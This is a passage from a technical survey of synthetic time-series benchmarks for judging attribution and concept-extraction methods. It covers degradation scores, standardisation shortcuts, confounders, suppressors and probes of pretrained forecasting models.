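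Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the scores were right by comparing each group's share of the total positive score with its share of the drop. None of the six methods matched the theoretical line. They advise reading the scores as a ranking. A cell with a score of 0.10 matters more than one with 0.05, but it doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

### Results since 2023

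The bottom of this ranking has been more stable than the top. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) tested the same six methods on a four-channel version of the synthetic data and on 20 public datasets. KernelSHAP came last on all the public datasets by average score drop. But DeepSHAP, which ranked fourth for the transformer on the original synthetic data, came first for a transformer on the new version. On the public datasets, DeepSHAP was best for convolutional networks and Shapley value sampling was best for the other two model designs.

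Averages also hid large differences between series. In one test on the synthetic data, corrupting the 15% of cells that DeepSHAP ranked highest caused an average drop of 0.66, but the drop was close to zero for some series. Wei and colleagues point out that the prediction for a series far from the model's decision boundary may be hard to change even if the explanation is correct. Training the transformer to give better-calibrated probabilities made the results more consistent across series without changing the ranking of the methods.

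In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) used Turbé and colleagues' metrics but dropped the corrupted training, because the added noise made classifiers other than deep networks less accurate. Instead, they used four kinds of replacement value to check whether the scores were stable. On five real datasets, the score depended mostly on the dataset and the classifier, and how the series was divided into segments usually made little difference. This extends the earlier finding about network design to classifiers that aren't neural networks.

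*WinTSR* (2024) introduces a windowed version of TSR and compares it with ten other methods on recent networks. *EXCODER* (2026) argues that because TSR scores individual time points, it may obscure how the steps in a pattern depend on each other. Any map over time steps has a related limit. In the sine-wave data, such a map can show where a wave is but not that its frequency determines the label. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) addresses this limit by applying integrated gradients to invertible transforms of the series.

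*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) later used the original benchmark and reported higher precision and recall after training networks to rely less on inputs with small gradients. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) still uses that method as a baseline, but on different planted data. Recent papers mostly use smaller collections of planted shapes and sequences, so the scores don't directly show progress since 2020.

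Results on the newer data show that a method designed for time series isn't always better than a general one. *ShapeX* (2025) reports AUPRCs for an LSTM on four such datasets. Integrated gradients, a general method, beat Dynamask, which was designed for time series, on all four, by 0.475 to 0.400 on one and 0.445 to 0.234 on another. The paper's own method, built around short characteristic shapes, reached 0.742 and 0.817 on two of them. *CoLaX* (2026) uses the same four datasets with transformers.

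The newer masks can also leave out evidence that a model uses. *AnchorMoE* (2026) presents a dataset with four channels, 128 steps and three classes, where each series has a short pattern in noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. The whole last channel also has a weak offset that depends on the class, but the mask doesn't mark it. Averaging that channel over its 128 steps reduces the noise to about 0.016. If the offsets of two classes differed by only 0.1, a model could tell those classes apart 99.9% of the time from the unmarked channel alone.

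## Classes that differ in the size or length of the planted pattern

In most of the earlier datasets, the label depends on a pattern's presence, sign or position. Baer and colleagues instead planted the same kind of pattern in both classes and varied only its strength or length. They scored each explanation against the mask and with a perturbation test, and the class whose explanations scored better on one measure often scored worse on the other.

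### Eight datasets

The four patterns are a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave that repeats every ten steps and a trend that rises from zero. Each appears in two datasets:

- In the amplitude dataset, the window lasts 60 steps, and the pattern's amplitude is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1.
- In the length dataset, the amplitude is always 2, and the window lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

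Each dataset has 1,000 training series. The two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, are both convolutional. The three attribution methods are the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Both networks reached at least 90% accuracy on every dataset, except for InceptionTime on the amplitude dataset with pulses, where it reached 72%.

### The degradation score

The perturbation test is the degradation score, the average gap in confidence between a run of replacements that starts with the highest-scored steps and one that starts with the lowest-scored. After i replacements, with either zeros or noise, let hᵢ be the network's confidence in the series' class in the highest-first run and lᵢ its confidence in the lowest-first run. With m replacements in all,

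degradation score = (1/m) × Σ (lᵢ − hᵢ)

Suppose confidence is 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 in the highest-first run and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 in the lowest-first run. The gaps are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, so the score is 0.40. The lowest-first run is a control, because replacing values can change a prediction even when those steps are irrelevant.

Baer and colleagues set m, the number of steps replaced, to the length of the planted window. In the length datasets, m is 30 in class 0 and 60 in class 1, which makes their scores hard to compare. If the highest-first run destroyed the prediction after 20 replacements and the lowest-first run did no harm, the score would be about 0.33 in class 0 and 0.67 in class 1.

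### Scores by class

The table shows results from the paper's appendix, averaged over both networks, all three attribution methods and, for the degradation score, both kinds of replacement. The mask score is the normalised AUPRC, which is about 0 at chance.

| Dataset | Mask score, class 0 | Mask score, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
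| Amplitude, pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Amplitude, sine | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Amplitude, trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Length, level shift | 0.09 | 0.01 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Length, pulse | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Length, sine | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Length, trend | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The mask score favours class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, on seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score favours class 0 on six. The two scores favour opposite classes on five datasets. One of the clearest cases is occlusion on ResNet with sine waves of different amplitude. Its mask score was 0.31 in class 0 and 0.68 in class 1, but its degradation score with zeros as replacements was 0.56 in class 0 and 0.23 in class 1.

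The level shift that varies in length is the exception in the mask scores. Both networks classified every test series correctly, yet the explanations for class 1 averaged only 0.01. The gradient on ResNet scored 0.48, while the other five combinations of network and method all scored below zero, the lowest being occlusion on InceptionTime at −0.18. A ranking that put all 60 marked steps last would score about −0.27, so these five mostly ranked the background above the planted shift.

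Baer and colleagues suspect that the methods highlighted the changepoints. That would explain a score near zero, but probably not one this far below zero, because about half of the highlighted steps would still lie inside the mask.

They also computed the rank correlation between the two scores across the series in each class, which ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. On the amplitude dataset with sine waves, for example, it was −0.18 in class 0 and 0.11 in class 1. Weak correlations are not very surprising, because the series in one class differ only in their noise and in the position of the window, so much of the variation in either score may be random. But the two scores can also disagree when averaged for each method. On ResNet, integrated gradients had the worst mask score of the three methods for the weaker sine waves (0.17) but the best degradation score (0.66).

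### The contradiction comes mostly from one network

Baer and colleagues conclude that the perturbation test measures how sensitive the model is to the replaced steps, and that this is a poor stand-in for whether an explanation finds the planted pattern. They also conclude that attribution methods really do perform differently across classes, since the mask scores differ by class too.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the averages don't show how much the networks differ. Excluding the level shifts, where degradation scores were low in both classes, the two scores favour opposite classes on all six remaining datasets with ResNet, but the same class on four of them with InceptionTime. With trends of different amplitude, for example, the average degradation score was 0.43 in class 0 and −0.04 in class 1 on ResNet, compared with 0.14 and 0.41 on InceptionTime. The data were the same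 for both networks, so the patterns alone can't explain which class does better.

One possible cause is that each network tends to predict a particular class when a series is unlike those it was trained on. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, had found similar class differences on four real datasets and suggested that a network may associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one class. Replacing important steps with zero could then strengthen a prediction for that class. If ResNet tended to predict class 1 for altered series, its class 1 predictions would stay the same in both runs and the degradation score would be near zero. Consistent with this, its average scores for class 1 on the six datasets lie between −0.08 and 0.07.

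The later paper argues that the networks' high accuracy rules out a bias towards one class. But accuracy on intact series doesn't show how a network responds to altered ones. A tester could check for such a bias directly by feeding each network pure noise and series of zeros.

The earlier paper also proposes a score that penalises differences between classes. For two classes with average degradation scores D₀ and D₁, it is

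adjusted score = average score − α × |D₁ − D₀| / 2

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With equally large classes and α = 1, this is simply the lower of the two class scores. It therefore prevents a good result in one class from hiding a bad one in the other, but it can't show whether the explanation or the network's response to the replacements caused the gap.

### A faithful explanation can fail against the mask

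The mask scores may also differ by class for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations. With a level shift of 2, a marked step has a higher value than an unmarked one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for a shift of 1. Using the raw values as attribution scores, without looking at the model, would therefore also give better mask scores on class 1 of the amplitude dataset.

Parts of some patterns are also too faint to matter much. Only 39% of the steps in a pulse's window rise by more than half the pulse's amplitude, and the trend starts from zero. The mask marks the whole window in both cases. On the length dataset with trends, occlusion and integrated gradients scored at or slightly below zero for both classes when applied to ResNet, although the network's accuracy was 93%.

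In the length datasets, the absence of the pattern is also evidence of the class. A network can identify a short level shift from the background values on either side, where a long shift would have continued, but the mask marks those values as irrelevant.

The sign of the scores may matter even more. With the level shifts of different length, a network could add up all 150 values, before any rescaling, and answer "class 1" if the total exceeds 90. The total averages 60 in class 0 and 120 in class 1, with a standard deviation of about 12, so this network would be right 99% of the time. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would score each step in proportion to its value. The scores would have the same sign as the values when explaining a class 1 prediction and the opposite sign when explaining a class 0 prediction, because high values are evidence for class 1 and against class 0. A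 marked step would therefore outrank an unmarked one 92% of the time in class 1 but only 8% of the time in class 0, although both explanations describe the network exactly.

The degradation score can still be positive for that class 0 explanation. Its highest-ranked steps are the most negative background values, and replacing them with zero raises the total. After about 20 replacements, the total for a typical series crosses 90 and the prediction flips. Replacing the lowest-ranked steps removes the level shift and leaves the prediction at class 0. With 30 replacements, the score would be roughly 0.3.

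This can explain only part of the results, because class 0 explanations usually scored above chance. It also works only if the scores keep their signs. Baer and colleagues describe ranking steps by attribution score and don't mention taking absolute values.

### A shortcut created by standardising each series

To standardise a series, a researcher subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. If each series gets its own mean and standard deviation, a level shift changes the values outside its window too. Take a shift of size A that covers a share p of the steps, in noise with variance one. On average,

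mean of the series = pA

variance of the series = 1 + A²p(1 − p)

The background had a mean of 0 before standardising, so its new mean is

−pA / √(1 + A²p(1 − p))

When A = 2 and the shift lasts 60 of 150 steps, p is 0.4 and the result is −0.8/1.4, or −0.57. When the shift lasts 30 steps, p is 0.2 and the result is −0.4/1.28, or −0.31. The same calculation for the weaker shift gives −0.36.

| Level shift | Mean outside the window | Mean inside the window | Standard deviation of the noise |
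|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1, 60 steps | −0.36 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Size 2, 60 steps | −0.57 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Size 2, 30 steps | −0.31 | 1.25 | 0.78 |

Every background step therefore carries some information about the class. In the length dataset, a model would guess the class correctly about 57% of the time from one background step and about 91% of the time from the average of 60. The classes also no longer differ only in length, because the short shift now has a higher plateau than the long one.

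Sine waves don't change the mean of the series, since each window contains whole periods, but a stronger wave increases the standard deviation that the researcher divides by. Dividing by it would shrink the background noise in the amplitude dataset to 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1, so a model could tell the classes apart by how much the background fluctuates.

A model that relied on the background level could also produce degradation scores that differ between the classes. In a series with a long level shift (class 1), replacing 60 background steps with zero raises the background mean from −0.57 to −0.19, which is closer to the value for a short shift (class 0). The lowest-first run would then damage the class 1 prediction too, and the degradation score would fall. In a series with a short shift, replacing 30 background steps raises the mean from −0.31 to −0.23, further from the class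 1 value, so the class 0 prediction would not be damaged.

All this depends on how Baer and colleagues standardised their data. They write that "all instances undergo standardization" and that zero is in effect the sample mean, which suggests one mean per series but doesn't settle the question. Baer's later software package, xaitimesynth, doesn't settle it either, because its standardising function rescales whatever array it receives, according to the package's *Utilities* page, and that could be one series or a whole dataset. If the experiment used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset, the background would look the same in both classes and this shortcut would not exist. Even if the shortcut did exist, the experiment doesn't show that the networks used it.

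### The xaitimesynth package

Baer released the package, xaitimesynth, in March 2026 so that researchers wouldn't have to rewrite this kind of generator for every study. The user describes each class as a background plus one or more patterns. Backgrounds include noise, random walks, seasonal waves and trends. A pattern's position can be fixed or random, and it can appear in only some channels of a multichannel series. The package adds the parts together and records a mask for each pattern in each series.

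It compares explanations with these masks using eight measures, including AUPRC, AUROC and the share of total attribution inside the mask. Another, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring step lies inside the mask. The package contains no attribution methods or perturbation tests, so users must get those from other libraries.

Baer warns of shortcuts that arise when signal statistics differ between classes, and the paper's code example might contain one. One class has an upward pulse and the other has a sine wave. Only the pulse raises the mean of its series. The example then standardises the data, and if the package does this separately for each series, the background will be lower in the pulse class.

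Standardising is the default, but users can turn it off, as xaitimesynth's *Custom Data Generation* guide does when it rebuilds the classic Cylinder-Bell-Funnel dataset. The classes in this dataset are a plateau, a rising ramp and a falling ramp. The window's length varies at random between 32 and 96 of the 128 steps, and the pattern's height also varies. Both have the same distributions in every class, so neither length nor peak height alone reveals the class. This design therefore avoids the class contrasts that made Baer and colleagues' scores hard to compare.

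### Checks for a designer

A designer can test for most of these problems before trusting the scores:

- **Train a model on the background alone.** Its accuracy on new series should be close to 50% for two equally common classes. With 300 test series, anything above about 56% suggests a leak. The input has to come from the finished series, after any standardising. xaitimesynth's *Data Structure* guide shows that the package stores each background separately, but if the stored copy predates the standardising, a model trained on it would miss the shortcut derived above. Simply cutting out the planted window won't work either when its length depends on the class, because the number of remaining steps would reveal the class. The designer can give the model the same number of background steps from every series instead.
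- **Compare simple statistics.** The mean and standard deviation of the unmarked steps should be the same in both classes. This takes a few lines of code and would expose both versions of the standardising shortcut.
- **Change the standardising.** The designer can use one mean and one standard deviation, computed from the whole training set, and retrain the model. If the explanations move from the background into the window, the original model was probably using the shortcut.
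- **Score explanations that ignore the model.** Random scores show the chance level, and the raw values of the series show how easy the pattern is to find without a model. In xaitimesynth's *Package Overview*, random scores on 50 series got a normalised AUPRC of 0.07, so small positive values needn't mean anything.
- **Report each class and each network separately.** In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the average over both networks hid the fact that the two kinds of score mostly agreed on InceptionTime.
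- **Test the replacement values.** If replacing only background steps changes the prediction, the perturbation test is measuring more than the loss of the pattern. Standardising each series would cause this even with random noise as the replacement, because noise with mean 0 and variance one would no longer match a background with mean −0.57 and standard deviation 0.71.

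## Planted patterns with a confounder beside them

Shortcuts can get into planted data by accident, but designers also plant confounders on purpose. A confounder is a second pattern that is more common in one class but doesn't define it. Designers include one to check whether an explanation highlights the pattern that does define the class.

But the network may have learned the confounder, in which case the designer's mask no longer gives the correct answer. Suppose each series has 400 steps. Class 1 has a faint square pulse at steps 101 to 140, which the mask marks. The confounder is a clear triangular pulse at steps 301 to 340 that appears in 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0. One network responds only to the square and another only to the triangle. One explanation puts 90% of its attribution on the square and 5% on the triangle, and a second does the reverse. In the table, the first number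 is the share of attribution on the mask, and the second is the share on the steps that the network uses.

| | Explanation mostly on the square | Explanation mostly on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the square | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Network uses the triangle | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.90 |

In the bottom row, the wrong explanation scores higher against the mask. The faithful one scores 0.05, while the one that leaves out the network's reliance on the triangle scores 0.90. To find out which row applies, the designer can generate new series with the triangle in half of each class. The network's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50% if it uses the triangle and stay the same if it doesn't.

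### The CENDRe datasets

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, included confounders in a set of tests for concept extraction. Methods of this kind search a network's activations for recurring patterns, so the researcher doesn't need labelled examples of each concept, as for a concept activation vector. Their own method, also called CENDRe, works on convolutional networks:

1. At each time step, it joins the activations of several layers into one long vector.
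2. It groups these vectors into 50 small clusters and merges those into a few concepts, choosing the number that gives the best-separated groups.
3. It computes a presence score, which is high when a vector is close to its own cluster's centre and far from those of other concepts. The positive part of this score's gradient with respect to the input is the concept's mask.
4. It rates the concept's importance by how far the mask overlaps with the inputs to which the class outputs are sensitive.

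They generated 27 datasets of 1,000 series, each 400 steps long, with slow sine waves and noise as the background.

| Family | What the designers planted | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Local shapes | A square, triangle or half-circle lasting 40 steps, at a random place | 9 |
| Frequency bands | Sine waves at 70–75, 125–130 or 170–175 hertz | 6 |
| Two channels | One shape in a random channel, or two shapes that each have their own channel | 6 |
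| Confounded shapes | A third shape beside the two that define the classes | 6 |

In the last family, the confounder appears in 40% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, in 50% of each, or in 60% of class 0 and 40% of class 1. The first and last settings are mirror images, so the confounder has only two strengths, zero and weak. Guessing the class from the confounder alone would be right 60% of the time at best. The two shapes that define the classes fully determine the label and are easy to see, with a height of 1 in noise of 0.05. A network that classifies nearly every series correctly can't be relying much on the confounder, so these datasets hardly test the bottom row of the table above. Testing that row would require a confounder that is easier to learn than the true pattern and almost as reliable.

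### Masks for absence and for frequency

If one class contains a square and the other contains only background, a network can learn "no square" as easily as "square". Holzapfel and colleagues therefore give the absence of each pattern its own mask, which covers the regions without the pattern. Otherwise, a faithful explanation that highlighted the empty background would count as wrong. But absence has no particular location, so in a series without a square the mask covers all 400 steps, and any step an explanation highlights falls inside it.

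The frequency patterns have a similar problem in the time domain. The added sine waves run through the whole series, so a mask over time steps would mark every step. The same pattern is narrow in the frequency domain. A series of 400 steps sampled at 400 hertz has 201 frequency bins, each 1 hertz wide, and a band such as 70–75 hertz covers only six.

To get a mask over frequencies, CENDRe places an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network. The predictions stay the same, but the method can now take gradients with respect to each frequency:

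mask at frequency f = max(0, ∂(presence) / ∂(ln P_f))

where P_f is the power at that frequency. The mask is high where a small percentage increase in power would make the concept more strongly present.

Holzapfel and colleagues limited the frequency data to one channel because they expected networks given two to learn incidental shapes in the slow background instead of the bands. They add that such a benchmark is informative only if the data largely determine what a model learns, which they already doubt for some of the simpler datasets.

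### What the scores can show

Both scores use relevance mass accuracy, the share of a mask's weight that falls inside a ground-truth mask. The representation score takes the best-matching concept for each planted pattern or absence and averages the results. The importance score weights each concept's best match by the concept's importance.

CENDRe has three variants. Two set the number of concepts automatically, one using the silhouette, a measure of cluster separation, and the other using the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. The third uses k-means with a preset number. The other two methods are ECLAD-ts, by the same researchers, and MultiVISION, which clusters the stretches of input that strongly activate neurons. The averages below cover 11 training runs of each of three network designs.

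| | Local shapes: representation | Local shapes: importance | Frequency bands: representation | Frequency bands: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENDRe, silhouette | 0.651 | 0.792 | 0.510 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | 0.633 | 0.858 | 0.511 | 0.791 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.571 | 0.701 |
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 | – | – |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 | – | – |

The three methods with a preset number of concepts had an advantage on the representation score, because Holzapfel and colleagues tried five numbers of concepts and reported the one that scored best.

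The absence masks make all these figures hard to interpret. If the absence mask is everything outside the shape, as the description suggests, a useless concept whose mask spreads evenly over all 400 steps would get an importance score of about 0.95, higher than any method's average. This is because 90% of the concept's mask would lie inside the absence mask when the shape is present, and 100% when it isn't. Its representation score would be about 0.5, because its poor match with the shape is averaged with its excellent match with the shape's absence.

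That may explain why MultiVISION has a higher importance score than ECLAD-ts, even though its concepts follow no coherent pattern in the example plots. It also means that a representation score of 0.51 on the frequency data is not evidence that CENDRe found the bands. The plots are better evidence because they show concepts concentrated at the planted frequencies.

On the local shapes, ECLAD-ts and CENDRe both score clearly above 0.5. ECLAD-ts marks the whole square, while CENDRe gives more weight to the corners. CENDRe's lower representation score must come mainly from weight it puts outside the shape, because relevance mass accuracy doesn't penalise a mask for covering only part of a shape. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the score is lower partly because CENDRe stays faithful to a network that uses only part of the shape. A network that separates squares from triangles could well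 do that, since both shapes reach the same height in the middle and differ most at the ends, but this alone wouldn't lower the score.

The results for confounders are limited. For the confounded shapes, Holzapfel and colleagues pooled all three rates in one plot, so the scores at each rate are unknown. The plot is based on three training runs per network. The methods ranked much as before. HDBSCAN found no concepts in 5 of the 54 runs.

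Numbers with and without a confounder exist only for the frequency data, where the third band appears in half of each class:

| | Representation: without | Representation: with | Importance: without | Importance: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENDRe, silhouette | 0.527 | 0.494 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | 0.527 | 0.494 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.587 | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.686 |

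Every score falls by about 0.03. The drop in the representation score is too consistent to be due to chance, but the importance score varies so much between runs that its drop might be due to chance.

Even a large effect might not show up in the importance score. A confounding triangle lies entirely in a region without a square, so a concept located exactly on the triangle matches the mask for the square's absence. A method could therefore give all its importance to the confounder without being penalised. Holzapfel and colleagues intended the uneven rates to penalise such a method more strongly, but the formula doesn't seem to do this.

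### ECLAD-ts and the sign of importance

The earlier method comes from Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*. It also clusters activations step by step, but a concept's mask is simply the set of steps assigned to its cluster. There were three synthetic datasets:

- In the first, one class has a planted pattern on a background of square waves, and the other has only the background. Uninterrupted background counts as a second pattern.
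- In the second, one class has an upward bump and the other a downward bump.
- In the third, there are two channels and three classes: a pattern in channel 1, a different pattern in channel 2, or neither.

To compute importance, the researcher takes the distance g between the network's outputs for the different classes and adds up its gradient over the concept's steps:

importance = average over series of Σ ∂g/∂xₜ, for steps t in the concept

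The result is then scaled to between −1 and 1. Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a positive value as a concept that helps to separate the classes and a negative value as one that makes the network less sure. However, the gradient describes the effect of raising the values at those steps, not the effect of the concept being present. Raising the values inside a downward bump flattens it. A network that relied on the bump would then separate the classes less clearly, so the bump would get a negative score even though it is good evidence. The second dataset contains this kind of pattern. In the CENDRe paper, the same researchers write that the sign of their new importance score has no meaning by itself.

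All the networks in these tests reached 100% validation accuracy. The importance score was the average importance of concepts that matched a planted pattern minus that of the other concepts, and ECLAD-ts had the best average score on each dataset. On the bumps, neither MultiVISION nor ConceptSHAP (a method designed for images) ever produced a matching concept. On the two-channel data, only ECLAD-ts produced one. A year later, ECLAD-ts had the lowest importance score of all five methods on different data and with a different formula, so its earlier lead may have depended on how the researchers measured importance.

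In the first dataset, the most important concept was the uninterrupted background. Holzapfel and colleagues call this result shortcut learning, which seems too strong. The background is unbroken exactly when the pattern is absent, so a network that detects one has also detected the other.

### Causal and associational attribution

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions*, compare two ways of measuring how much one segment of a series contributes to a prediction. Both replace the segment with generated values, keep the rest of the series, and compare the classifier's output f. They differ in the data used to train the generator:

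causal = log₂(average f, segment generated as in class 1) − log₂(average f, segment generated as in class 0)

associational = log₂(f for the real series) − log₂(average f, segment generated from all classes)

Their method, CausalConceptTS, uses a diffusion model as the generator and, in medical data, healthy patients as class 0.

They illustrate the difference with a sine wave of amplitude a, where the classifier's output is a/2. Amplitudes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in class 0 and from 1 to 2 in class 1. Suppose 80% of the series belong to class 1 and one of them has an amplitude of 1.1, which gives an output of 0.55. The average output is 0.75 in class 1, 0.25 in class 0 and 0.65 overall. The causal attribution is log₂(0.75/0.25), or 1.58, and the associational one is log₂(0.55/0.65), or −0.24. (The paper's own calculation averages the logarithms instead, which gives a causal attribution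 of 2.)

The series has a smaller amplitude than most, which lowers its output compared with the average. The negative sign is consistent with this, although Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff consider it unnatural for a series in class 1. The causal figure is the same for every series in class 1, so it can't explain why this one got only 0.55.

On real data, the associational and causal attributions sometimes had opposite signs. In electrocardiograms from patients with a heart attack, the T-wave in one lead had a negative associational effect and a positive causal one. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favour the causal result because it agrees with the medical literature. That argument assumes that the classifier learned what the literature describes, but an explanation should help to test that assumption.

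"Causal" here refers to the effect on the classifier's output, but confounding can remain. If heart attack patients are older than the controls, a generator trained on their recordings will also reproduce the effects of age, unless researchers match patients and controls by age or give the generator their ages. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff acknowledge that they don't adjust for such factors. In the planted example, a generator trained on class 1 would put a triangle in 90% of its series, and the attribution would include the classifier's response to the triangle.

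### Suppressors

A confounder carries information about the label. A suppressor carries none, yet the best model uses it. In the standard example, as told by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, one channel records a signal z plus some interference h, such as electrical hum, and the other records only the hum:

x₁ = z + h

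x₂ = h

The signal z is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. If the hum has a standard deviation of 2, a model that uses only channel 1 is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only channel 2 is right 50% of the time. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly and is always right.

Suppose the signal is 1 and the hum is −3, so the channels are −2 and −3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives channel 1 a score of −2 and channel 2 a score of 3. These scores make the only channel with any signal look like evidence against the correct class, and the hum like evidence for it. They describe the model's arithmetic correctly but match a mask of the signal very poorly.

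Channel 2 is informative only when combined with channel 1. If channel 1 reads 4, a hum of 3 indicates one class and a hum of 5 indicates the other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become dependent once their common effect is fixed.

Suppressors are probably common in time series because neighbouring steps often share noise. For example, when Ismail and colleagues plant a block in an autoregressive background, the step just before the block is a suppressor, because the best linear classifier uses it only to cancel noise.

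Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores that common methods give when the two channels share only part of their noise. The gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does a simple perturbation test, since removing the suppressor worsens the predictions. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best model gives both channels about equal weight.

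One method that gives the suppressor zero is the activation pattern, the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the hum example, the output is z, which has a covariance of 1 with channel 1 and 0 with channel 2.

An earlier experiment found the same split. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets of 64-pixel images. The signal occupied two corners, and a distractor overlapped one of them and filled a third. They trained linear classifiers and scored explanations against a mask of the signal. With a strong signal, the activation pattern had a near-perfect AUROC, while LIME and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a pixel's values are shuffled) stayed around 0.6. Permutation importance even scored the corner with only the distractor higher than the corner with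 only the signal. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the test to non-linear image problems.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an explanation should highlight an input only if the input is statistically associated with the label. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the level expected for the patient's age. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor.

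One reply is that the model does use age, so a faithful explanation has to include it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make the general case for this view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, although they write about Shapley values, not suppressors. They compare a version of Shapley values that changes inputs independently with one that respects the correlations between inputs. The first was better at identifying which changes would lower the model's predicted risk for rejected loan applicants, and the second was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose, but that being faithful to the model is best for most uses.

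Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the hum example, a change in the actual hum would alter both channels equally and leave the output unchanged, but editing the recording of channel 2 alone would change the output. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about which of the two changes an explanation should describe. Planted data can't settle that disagreement.

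The disagreement does determine what a designer should count as correct:

| Input | Mask of the true pattern | Associated with the label | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pattern, learned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confounder, learned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Confounder, ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suppressor, learned | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Haufe and colleagues' rule therefore excludes suppressors but allows confounders, even those the model ignores. Someone checking a model for shortcuts needs to use the last column.

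Wilming and colleagues show that even the version of Shapley values that respects correlations gives the suppressor a non-zero score. Methods that score one input at a time avoid this, but on time series they can make the opposite error and give credit to a step the model doesn't use. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a model that uses only step 2 of a series in which step 2 depends on step 1. Step 1 helps to predict the model's output, so a method that measures this gives it credit. The activation pattern has the same weakness. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 and equal variance, a step next to the one the model uses gets 90% of that step's score, and a step five places away still gets 59% if the correlation decays at the same rate.

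## Synthetic changepoints shown to pretrained time-series models

In most of the tests described so far, the model learned from the planted data. Researchers can also run a planted test on a time-series foundation model, a large network already trained on many real series to forecast new ones. They leave the weights fixed, feed the model synthetic series and train a probe, usually a small linear model that predicts a concept from the model's activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe's direction is a concept activation vector.

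The model can't have learned shortcuts peculiar to the generator, because its training data didn't include the generator's series, but the probe still can. If level shifts have a random size Δ, equally often up or down, and start at a random step τ, the mean of a long series is about Δ times the share of steps after the onset. That mean alone accounts for 75% of the variance in Δ, so a network that only averaged its input would seem to represent the size of the shift.

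Pretrained models raise a new problem because forecasting may never have required them to represent the changepoint. After a lasting level shift, a good forecast continues at the new level. This requires an estimate of that level but not of the jump's size, and the onset τ matters only for determining which earlier values to ignore. If a probe can't find τ, the model may have discarded it.

### Seven generators and their normalisation

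In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) ran this kind of test on two pretrained models, Chronos and MOMENT, using seven concepts. Z-scoring standardises each series separately.

| Concept | Series | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ | z-score |
| Level shift | noise, plus Δ from step τ on | none |
| Random walk | xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ | none |
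| Spectral | sum of sine waves, plus noise | z-score |
| Time-warped | sine wave on a randomly stretched time axis, plus noise | z-score |
| Trend | xₜ = βt + εₜ | z-score |
| Variance shift | noise with standard deviation σ₁ before τ and σ₂ from τ on | none |

They left three concepts unnormalised because the level or magnitude is the signal. For trends, z-scoring nearly erases differences in slope. With 256 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.0134 and 0.0135. The noise standard deviation shrinks to 0.13 and 0.07 respectively, so a probe that recovers the original slope may be measuring the noise level instead.

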